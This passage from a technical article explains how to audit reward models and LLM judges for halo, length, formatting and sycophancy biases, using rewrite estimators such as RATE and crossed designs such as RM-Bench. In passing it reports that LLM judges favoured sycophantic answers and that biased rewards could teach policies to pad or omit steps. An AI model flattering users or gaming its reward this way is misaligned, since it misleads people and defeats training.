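The same difficulty can be less obvious in a larger matrix. If all the scores are moderately correlated, the traits may be correlated because helpful responses also tend to be honest and detailed. Or the methods may be correlated because the reward model, the judge and the human raters all score polished answers higher. When the loadings are nearly equal, both explanations predict almost the same matrix, and the software can attribute the shared correlation to either traits or methods with little effect on the fit. The factor model is least able to separate the two when every method may share a bias,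 which is the case that matters most when testing a reward model.

Simpler models avoid some of these failures by assuming things that should be estimated from the data. One assumes the methods are uncorrelated, which is implausible for a reward model trained on GPT-4 data and a GPT-4 judge. Another removes one method's factor, and a third replaces method factors with correlations among the error terms. Marsh and colleagues report that experts disagree on which model to use. They also point out that the standard models add trait and method effects together, so these models can miss a judge that separates most traits well but confuses one pair.

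Marsh and colleagues recommend their less ambitious approach, which tests Campbell and Fiske's criteria, with standard errors, on correlations corrected for measurement error. Each combination of trait and method needs several indicators, preferably at least three. For a reward matrix, these could be three human raters, three wordings of the judge's prompt, and three reward models trained with different random seeds. Marsh and colleagues suggest using more than 200 cases, and they adjust for similarities among students in the same class. Responses to the same prompt need a similar adjustment.

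Their example used data from 18,047 school students on five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, in each of five subjects, with subject taking the place of method. Correlations for the same trait in different subjects averaged 0.43. That was 0.28 higher than for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. The standard error was about 0.005, so even the 0.04 difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. With a large audit set, a reward model could likewise pass because of a difference that is statistically significant but too small to be useful.

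Marsh and colleagues set no cut-off for how high a correlation between traits may be. Rönkkö and Cho do suggest thresholds, based on how researchers in their field have interpreted corrected correlations. They use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval:

| Upper limit | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No evidence of a problem |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to 1 | Moderate problem |
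| 1 or above | Severe problem |

They present these as guidelines to adjust for each case and argue that simulations can't supply an ideal cut-off. In one of their examples, one thermometer works only above freezing and another only below. The two thermometers' readings correlate at about 0.45, although both measure temperature. Conversely, biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population and still be distinct concepts.

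In the invented matrix, the model's helpfulness and honesty outputs have a corrected correlation of 0.84. The upper limit is about 0.86 if the reliabilities are treated as known, which counts as a marginal problem under the thresholds. Its helpfulness and verbosity outputs have a corrected correlation of 0.63, with an upper limit of 0.67. That would raise no concern under the thresholds, even though the regression shows that training on this helpfulness output would strongly reward longer answers. The thresholds only address whether two scores can be distinguished, and two scores can be distinguishable even when verbosity strongly affects the helpfulness score. When a score is used as a reward, comparing it with independent human ratings matters more than any cut-off.

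### Evidence of halo

LLM judges' scores on different criteria are often highly correlated. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries from Chatbot Arena. Each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93.

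They also used a regression that allowed for curves and interactions to test how well the five criterion scores predicted the overall verdict. The scores left 26.2% of the variation in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek's figure was 70.8%.

If one impression had determined everything, DeepSeek's verdicts should have followed its criterion scores closely. They mostly didn't, so the second result is not more evidence of halo. Perhaps the verdicts depended on something outside the rubric or were simply inconsistent. The benchmark also adds some noise by recording "no preference" when it can't extract an answer. Converting the judgments to leaderboard ratings hid all of this, since the criteria then explained 99.8% of the variation. A developer who uses a judge as a reward trains on its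 individual verdicts, so the leaderboard figure offers little reassurance.

The correlations above 0.93 could also arise without halo. A strong language model tends to write answers that are more correct, more complete and better phrased than a weak one's, so even a judge that assessed each criterion separately would give correlated scores. To identify halo, a tester needs to estimate how closely the qualities themselves are related, for example by using a fact check to measure correctness and a different group of raters to measure style. If the judge's scores correlate much more strongly across criteria than these independent measurements do after correction for noise, halo is a good explanation.

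When independent measurements aren't available, researchers sometimes use a statistical model instead. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies. The statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The differences between a judge's actual and predicted scores can be correlated across competencies. For example, a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar may also tend to score it higher than predicted on argument. The average of these correlations is called residual halo. In the preregistered analysis, it averaged 0.264 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

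The human baseline came from two other sets of essays, written in English and marked on different traits. Sunkavalli later had the judges score those essays on the same traits as the human raters and fitted one model to both groups' scores.

| Comparison | Judges' residual halo | Human raters' residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered, different essays | Mean 0.264 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
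| Same essays, first set | Median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second set | Median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The preregistered comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as people. In a later check, no judge had more halo on the same essays than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli treats the later check as superseding the preregistered comparison but leaves the question open, partly because Sunkavalli decided to run the check after the first result was known.

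The human raters' residual halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, even though their marks were the same in both analyses. This is probably because the joint model estimated each essay's quality mainly from the judges, who greatly outnumbered the two human raters. If a human rater thought an essay was better than the judges did, all of that rater's marks for it would be higher than predicted, and the model would count this as halo even if the rater was right. Residual halo therefore depends on which raters are analysed together, so a tester can learn very little from comparing a value of 0.264 with a figure from another study.

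Changing the judge partway through an audit can produce a similar pattern. When Sunkavalli compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the newer version scored the same essays 133 points lower on a 1,000-point scale. If a tester switched from one version to the other halfway through the responses, scores on every criterion would fall together. That would raise the correlations between criteria even if neither version had a halo. A tester should score the whole audit set with one version, or centre the scores separately for each version.

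Scoring one criterion at a time seems to reduce halo. In an exploratory test on 125 of the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli gave six inexpensive judges a separate call for each competency. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Feuer and colleagues also tried separate scoring and found that the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the language models did not. Both findings can be true, because a judge could separate the criteria better and still put the same models at the top.

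The drop in halo could come from noise. Separate calls give each score its own random variation, which lowers correlations whether or not the judge has become better at distinguishing the criteria. To check, a tester can run each call several times, correct for the noise, and see whether each score now agrees better with human ratings of its own criterion. Separate calls also can't remove a bias that affects every call. A judge biased toward long answers may score them higher on correctness in one call and on honesty in the next.

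## Rewriting responses to isolate the effect of one surface trait

A correlation between length and reward doesn't show that length causes the higher reward, even after correction for noise and differences between prompts. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, Fein and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.267 between response length and the scores of the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. But the same model penalised verbosity in the maths test described earlier. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the contrast. The longer responses in the benchmark may also have been more complete or better written.

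To isolate the effect of length, a tester has to change a response's length and keep everything else the same, as Kobrin and colleagues proposed for SAT essays. Language models make it easy to rewrite thousands of responses, but they rarely change only what the tester asked for.

### Defining the effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the target as an average treatment effect, the quantity that a drug trial estimates when it compares treated and untreated patients. Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be versions of the same response with and without the trait, identical in every other way. With $X$ as the prompt, the average treatment effect is

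$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

A dataset contains only one of the two versions of each response, so the tester has to construct the other.

The same average can cover only the responses that already have the trait, which gives the effect on the treated (ATT), or only those that lack it, which gives the effect on the untreated (ATU):

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]$$

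The ATU and ATT can differ a lot. Suppose a reward model scores a 60-word answer well above a 20-word one but scores 300-word and 600-word answers about the same. The ATU for length would be large and the ATT close to zero. If the current policy writes short answers and the tester wants to know whether training will lengthen them, the ATU is more useful.

### Three estimators

The naive estimator compares responses as they occur in the data. If $n_1$ responses have the trait and $n_0$ lack it, the estimate is the difference between their average rewards:

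$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i,y_i)$$

More data can't fix this estimator. If the long answers in the dataset are also more helpful, the estimator measures the combined effect of length and helpfulness. It also compares answers to different prompts, so the arbitrary differences between prompts discussed in the last section affect its result.

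The single-rewrite estimator has a language model rewrite an original response $y$ into $y'$, which has the opposite value of the trait. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) has the language model rewrite $y'$ again to restore the trait's original value, producing $y''$. It then compares the reward model's scores for $y'$ and $y''$, without using the score for $y$.

| | Original has the trait | Original lacks the trait |
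|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | $R(x,y) - R(x,y')$ | $R(x,y') - R(x,y)$ |
| RATE | $R(x,y'') - R(x,y')$ | $R(x,y') - R(x,y'')$ |

The full procedure is:

1. Label each response as having the trait or not.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to the opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Have the language model rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the trait from the score of the version with it.
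5. Average these differences over the responses that originally had the trait to get the ATT, and over the others to get the ATU.
6. Average the ATT and ATU, weighted by $n_1$ and $n_0$, to get the ATE.

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter and paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

To see why the extra step matters, take a trait that should have no effect on the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Reber and colleagues put typos in 30% of the words of the reviews that did start with one. They then scored each version with a reward model called FsfairX. Two of the reviews scored as follows:

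| | Starts with a vowel, has typos | Starts with a consonant, no typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Effect of the vowel, single rewrite | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Effect of the vowel, RATE | 0.0 | −0.1 |

GPT-4o also corrected the typos in the first review when it changed the opening word, so the single-rewrite estimator compares a review full of typos with a clean one and counts the difference of 2.0 as an effect of the vowel. RATE compares two clean reviews and gives a difference of zero. For the two reviews together, the naive estimate is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, the single-rewrite estimate is −1.0 and the RATE estimate is −0.05.

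If tidying the text adds $c_1$ to the score of responses with the trait and $c_0$ to the score of the others, the single-rewrite estimate of the ATT is too low by $c_1$ and that of the ATU is too high by $c_0$. The ATE estimate is off by $(n_0c_0 - n_1c_1)/(n_0+n_1)$, which here is (0 − 2)/2 = −1. The two errors would cancel in the ATE if the groups were the same size and equally untidy, but the ATT and ATU estimates would still be wrong.

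### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response into the trait $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and features $\xi$ that it may change by accident (such as spelling).

The method assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the new $\xi$ comes from the same distribution whether the rewriter adds the trait or removes it. For example, GPT-4o may fix typos always or only sometimes, as long as it fixes them equally often in both directions.

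The assumption about the reward model is that the accidental changes add to or subtract from the score separately from everything else:

$$R(X,Y) = R_{W,Z}(X,W,Z) + R_{\xi}(X,\xi)$$

For a response that had the trait, write $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ for the accidental features of the two rewrites. The RATE difference is then

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) + R_\xi(x,\xi'')\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + R_\xi(x,\xi')\big]$$

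Because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, the two $R_\xi$ terms have the same average and cancel, leaving the effect of the trait. The same argument applies to responses that lacked the trait. The random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as with an ordinary average.

### Testing the estimators

A fair test needs a case where the true effect is known. In the vowel experiment, the effect should be about zero. Reber and colleagues gradually misspelled a larger share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. As they did, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

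In another test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and estimated the effect of length on its scores. They resampled the film reviews so that the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate changed sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downward, and the RATE estimate hardly changed.

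They also estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, an effect that should be positive. As they strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity in the data, the naive estimate grew, but the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite's estimate varied less.

A tester can check whether an estimator isolates a trait on any reward model, even without knowing the trait's true effect. The tester resamples the data to change how often the trait occurs together with another trait. If the estimate changes too, the estimator is not isolating the trait.

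### How much length bias remains

Reber and colleagues then compared RATE with the naive estimator on FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, three of the top models on RewardBench at the time. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that apparent length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. OffsetBias's developers had designed it to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it looked, and the changes may also have made the model penalise complexity.

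The RATE paper's appendix includes a random sample of eight answers from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit requests for simple explanations, with ArmoRM's scores for each version. The single-rewrite effect of length, calculated from these scores, is positive for all eight answers and averages 0.019. The RATE effect is positive for five and negative for three, and averages 0.002 with a standard error of about 0.003. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect precisely, but they show how much the choice of estimator can matter.

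In another ELI5 example, the two methods even give opposite signs for the effect of length. The original answer, on why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good, has about 70 words and scores 0.113. GPT-4o lengthened it to about 117 words, which scores 0.127, then shortened that version to about 56 words, which scores 0.138. The single-rewrite method compares the longer version with the original, so extra length appears to raise the score by 0.013, while RATE compares it with the shortened version, so extra length appears to lower the score by 0.011. The shortened version is tidier than the original and omits its web link, so ArmoRM may be rewarding the cleaner prose.

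A rewrite labeled "longer" or "shorter" may differ from the original by any number of words, so a tester should record the word counts and report how much the reward changes for a given increase, such as 100 words.

A RATE estimate covers only the extra text that the rewriter adds, so an estimate near zero doesn't show that a reward model is unaffected by the kind of length found in ordinary answers. If GPT-4o mostly adds padding, the result means that ArmoRM doesn't reward GPT-4o's padding. A policy in training may find other ways to write at length that the reward model does score higher.

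### When the assumptions fail

Lengthening an answer often adds information. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each correct state capital and nothing for length. An answer names 30 capitals, and the rewriter lengthens it by adding 10 more. If the rewriter then shortens the answer by trimming words but keeps all 40 capitals, RATE correctly finds no effect of length. If the rewriter instead cuts 10 capitals, RATE wrongly attributes a 10-point effect to length.

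In general, RATE cancels changes that survive the second rewrite, such as corrected typos. It can't cancel a change that the second rewrite undoes, because only one of the two versions it compares has that change. In the second case, the number of capitals depends on whether the rewriter is writing a long or short answer, which the assumption about the rewriter rules out.

Information lost in the first rewrite may also be missing from the second. In one example from HelpSteer, the original response lists five hit songs from the early 2000s. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote, "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction that still named no songs. The three responses scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, in that order. RATE compares the two rewrites and estimates the effect of helpfulness at 0.009, while the single-rewrite method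 compares the original with the first rewrite and estimates it at 0.043. The single-rewrite estimate is closer to the truth here, because the version RATE counts as helpful names no songs. Similarly, a rewriter that shortens a long answer and then lengthens it again may restore the word count but not the facts.

For length, the tester should rate both rewrites for accuracy and coverage and exclude pairs that differ on either. It also helps to measure the effects of padding and lost content separately, because a single figure for length would mix the two. *Judging the Judges* compares ordinary answers with padded versions, which a good judge should not prefer, and with truncated versions, which a good judge should rank lower. Three LLM judges favoured the padded versions, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, but they also chose the complete answer over the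 truncated one at least 88% of the time. A Claude judge slightly disfavoured padding (−0.12) and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

The assumption about the reward model fails when the trait's effect depends on something the rewriter changes. Suppose extra words raise the score by 0.5 in polished prose and lower it by 0.5 in casual prose, and the rewriter polishes everything. RATE would estimate the effect as +0.5 on a dataset of casual answers, when the true effect is −0.5.

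Some traits don't apply to every response. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the question ended up asking whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Reading a sample of the rewrites is the easiest way to catch such cases.

### Other ways to build the pairs

A program can add or remove some traits exactly, such as bold markers or extra spaces, without a language model or a second rewrite. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They found that on questions about political events, it gave higher scores on average to responses with three spaces between words instead of one. This preference is almost certainly a flaw, because the extra spaces don't benefit readers.

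For traits that do need a rewriter, Wang and colleagues make two rewrites of each original, one with the trait and one without, so that the rewriter tidies up both versions. They use three rewriters from different companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from one rewriter's habits. They acknowledge that this may still not fully separate the trait from other changes.

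Researchers measured how several kinds of formatting affect Skywork-V2-8B's scores, using 512 varied prompts and 64 requests for how-to guides. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Trait added | Varied prompts | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.39 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.17 |
| List | 0.02 ± 0.14 | 2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Emojis | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

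In the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of 2.30 corresponds to a 91% chance of winning the comparison. A tester who used only the varied prompts would have concluded that lists made no difference. Lists suit instructions, so the how-to result isn't necessarily a bias, but it shows that an average effect applies only to the mix of prompts it was measured on.

A further check is to add the trait to one response and remove it from another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two responses to the same prompt and a proposed explanation of why one scored higher. It adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. A rewriter that polishes everything would raise both scores, so a false explanation might pass the first test but would tend to fail the second. Only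 35% to 38% of the explanations that GPT-4o proposed passed both tests, depending on the reward model. Fewer than half passed even after He and colleagues trained models specifically to propose better explanations, which suggests that plausible accounts of what a reward model likes are often wrong.

### Comparing reward models with people on five traits

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the RATE method to build their pairs and took human preferences as their benchmark. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each trait. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated queries that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research.

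GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the trait, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Online workers judged four of the traits. The researchers judged vagueness because it required technical knowledge, so those judges knew what the study was testing. Four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data scored the pairs, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as LLM judges.

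Averaged over the four reward models, the rates of skew (preferring the exaggerated version) and miscalibration (disagreeing with the human majority) were:

| Trait | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration | Usable pairs | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% | 95 | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% | 89 | 71.9% |
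| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% | 91 | 77.3% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Above 50% | 98 | 85.7% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% | 85 | 74.1% |

Across the five traits, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. The limit for length follows from that average and the figures for the other four traits.

With 100 pairs, a percentage near 50 has a 95% margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 9.8 percentage points. Ties and split votes left fewer usable pairs, which raises the margin to between 10 and 11 points. Averaging four reward models doesn't reduce the margin much, because they scored the same pairs and were trained on the same data.

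The 89.5% preference for structure is far outside this margin, but the 60.1% preference for length is barely distinguishable from an even split, if at all. Comparison with people gives stronger evidence of length bias, because they preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. That 26-point gap has a margin of about 14, treating the two percentages as independent. The 27-point gap for jargon also exceeds its margin, although the reward models' 47.5% looks neutral on its own. Miscalibration is clearly lower for structure than for sycophancy, but the data can't reliably rank sycophancy against jargon or vagueness.

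Structure combines a high skew with low miscalibration because people preferred the structured version about as often as the reward models did. By this standard, the reward models were not biased towards structure. But the low miscalibration doesn't show that they could tell when structure was useful. If a model prefers the exaggerated version with probability $s$, people prefer it with probability $h$, and the two choices are unrelated, they disagree with probability

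$$s(1-h) + h(1-s)$$

If people and the reward models each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and their choices were unrelated, they would disagree 18.8% of the time, not far above the 12.6% in the table. A rule that always chose the structured version would disagree with people only 10.5% of the time, slightly less often than the reward models did. For jargon, unrelated choices would disagree 48.5% of the time. The actual rate was above 50%, so the reward models' choices had little or no connection with people's.

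The human votes are a weak standard for some traits. The agreement figure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people voting at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 75%. Agreement on length (71.9%) and sycophancy (74.1%) was no better than chance. People tended to prefer shorter answers overall, but the majority vote on any one pair may be close to random. Some of the miscalibration for these traits probably comes from the people rather than the reward models.

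Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the strength of each trait with the choices that people and a strong reward model made. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, a slight dislike of the exaggerated traits, and +0.36 for the reward model, a moderate preference for them. With about 90 pairs, the correlation for a single trait has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so −0.12 on one trait would be consistent with no preference. The difference between the two averages, however, is much too large to be sampling error.

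The LLM judges, however, preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, a gap well outside the margin of error. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Replacing a reward model with an LLM judge could therefore introduce a bias toward sycophancy even if it reduces another bias.

Some of the pairs differ in more than one trait. In an example of length bias, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the longer one adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a reference to cortisol, so it also has more information and more jargon. In an example of vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points. A reward model that preferred the vague answer might have been responding to its layout, since these models strongly favoured structure. In the appendix,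 the instruction for removing structure is also identical to the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a misprint, because that instruction would have left the lists in place, and answers with lists would be unlikely to lose 89.5% of comparisons to other lists.

A tester should measure all the traits in both versions before using such pairs to test a reward model, or to retrain one as Bharadwaj and colleagues later did. If the vague answers also contain more list items, the tester can rewrite them as prose and score them again.

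## Crossing correct and incorrect answers with plain and elaborate styles

Rewriting measures how a surface trait changes the reward, but not how that effect compares with the effect of quality. If a list adds 0.2 to the score, the problem is minor when correct answers score 3 points higher than wrong ones, but serious when they score only 0.1 higher. A factorial test measures both effects on the same prompts by scoring correct and incorrect answers in every style.

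The three answers about Schrödinger's cat nearly make up the smallest test of this kind:

| | Short | With the extra clause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.48 | No score |
| Wrong | 4.47 | 4.66 |

Suppose a correct answer with the clause scored 4.67. The clause would then add 0.19 whether or not the answer was correct, and correctness would add only 0.01 at either length. If that answer scored 5.50 instead, the reward model would penalize the error heavily in longer answers but barely in short ones. A test that varied only length or only correctness would not reveal that difference.

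A crossed test pairs every style equally often with correct and wrong answers, so a reward model can't use style to tell them apart. This also removes clues like the answer formats in RewardBench's maths problems. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), those formats favour reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

### How RM-Bench builds six answers to each prompt

RM-Bench uses this design on 1,327 prompts. Liu and colleagues began with one correct and one incorrect answer to each prompt.

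| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer to a factual question | The same answer with an error added |
| Maths | 529 | A GPT-4o solution that matches the reference answer | A GPT-4o solution that doesn't |
| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o program that passes its unit tests | A GPT-4o program that fails them |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | A refusal from GPT-4o | A harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model |
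| Safety, harmless requests that sound alarming | 157 | A helpful answer from GPT-4o | A refusal from GPT-4o, instructed to be overcautious |

To create the incorrect chat answers, they showed the model 23 examples of sentences with a mistake added, then asked it to add one to a correct answer. Human annotators checked that the original answer was accurate and that the new version contained an error.

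GPT-4o's answers tend to be long and full of Markdown, so the originals were used as the most elaborate style. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three versions of the correct answer with each of the three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

### From nine comparisons to three scores

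The nine comparisons form a three-by-three matrix. Each cell contains the percentage of prompts for which the correct answer in the row's style scores higher than the wrong answer in the column's style. The values below are invented, but their averages match the real averages for the reward model FsfairX on chat prompts to the nearest percentage point.

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
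|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 76% | 12% | 7% |
| Detailed | 96% | 70% | 37% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 97% | 87% | 70% |

*Normal accuracy* is the average of the diagonal, where both answers have the same style: (76 + 70 + 70)/3 = 72%. *Easy accuracy* is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer is more elaborate: (96 + 97 + 87)/3 = 93%. *Hard accuracy* is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more elaborate: (12 + 7 + 37)/3 = 19%.

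A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would have the same accuracy on easy, normal and hard comparisons. One that scored them only on elaborate style would have an accuracy of 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and zero on hard.

Log-odds put the effects of correctness and style on a common scale. Normal accuracy of 72% is 0.94 in log-odds, which is roughly the effect of correctness when style is equal. Easy accuracy is 2.64 and hard accuracy is −1.47. Half the difference between them, 2.06, is roughly the effect of the more elaborate style. On these prompts, style has about twice as much effect as correctness.

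Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A tester who has the raw scores should therefore also calculate two differences for each prompt: the average score of the three correct answers minus that of the three wrong ones, and the average score of the two Markdown answers minus that of the two concise ones.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When Liu and colleagues published RM-Bench in 2024, the reward model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. The safety questions raised that figure considerably. The model's hard accuracy was 34% on chat, 31% on code and 28% on maths, so it must have been about 93% on safety, where telling a refusal from a harmful answer is much easier than finding a mistake in a proof.

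The best scores have since risen a lot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and an experimental version trained on those pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |
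| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| The same model, experimental version (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on older Skywork data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |

The last row comes from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which trained the model as a baseline. That model's hard accuracy is lower than the 2024 leader's, so a recent reward model isn't necessarily robust. The data seems to matter a lot, but so does the starting model. The two 8-billion-parameter models in the V2 series differ by 16 points in hard accuracy, although they were trained on the same pairs.

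Hard accuracy can also rise without any improvement in recognising correct answers. A rule that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on hard and zero on easy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model whose own probabilities served as the reward, tends to favour plainer answers and does better on hard than on easy. When Wang and colleagues reweighted their training data to reduce style bias, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, while easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and normal accuracy by 1.5. The reward model became much less dependent on style but no better at judging correctness.

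Hard accuracies from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers can average them differently. The official scoring code weights the four domains equally. *BIASREDUCER* reports 58.3% for the reward model InternLM2-7B, but the RM-Bench paper reported 45.1%. Weighting explains most of the gap, since *BIASREDUCER*'s domain figures average 58.3% when prompts are weighted equally and 46.9% when domains are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also appears to weight prompts equally. It lists 59.7% for its 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, close to the 60.0% that *BIASREDUCER*'s domain figures give by prompt and well above the 54.9% they give by domain. The 2025 scores in the table may therefore be slightly high relative to the 2024 scores, but not by enough to change the overall pattern.

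Crossed answers can also test a reward model that scores several attributes separately. Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave to concise and detailed answers. Ideally, correct answers would get higher correctness scores at either length, and detailed answers would get higher verbosity scores whether or not they were correct. Correct and wrong answers separated clearly only in the safety domain and overlapped heavily in maths and code.

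It is less certain whether these scores predict the results of training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and the policies' performance on maths, code and safety tasks. For RewardBench the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51). These p-values imply about 12 data points, presumably four models on three kinds of task, which is too few to show reliably that the two correlations differ.

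### Testing for a penalty on length as well as a preference

Fein and colleagues ran a smaller crossed test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The same model rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same final answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the verbose correct ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184.

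Each reward model then compared the incorrect solution with the concise and verbose versions of the correct one. If length had no influence, the model would choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy, correct answer concise | Accuracy, correct answer verbose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
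| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, scored at about chance when the solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% on verbose solutions reflects almost entirely a preference for length, not skill at maths. The other four distinguished correct from incorrect solutions fairly well, but they did worse when the correct solution was lengthened, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell most of the way to chance.

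A policy trained on one of the four newer models might learn to leave out steps that a pupil needs. The test therefore has to be two-sided, with limits on how much accuracy can rise as well as how much it can fall.

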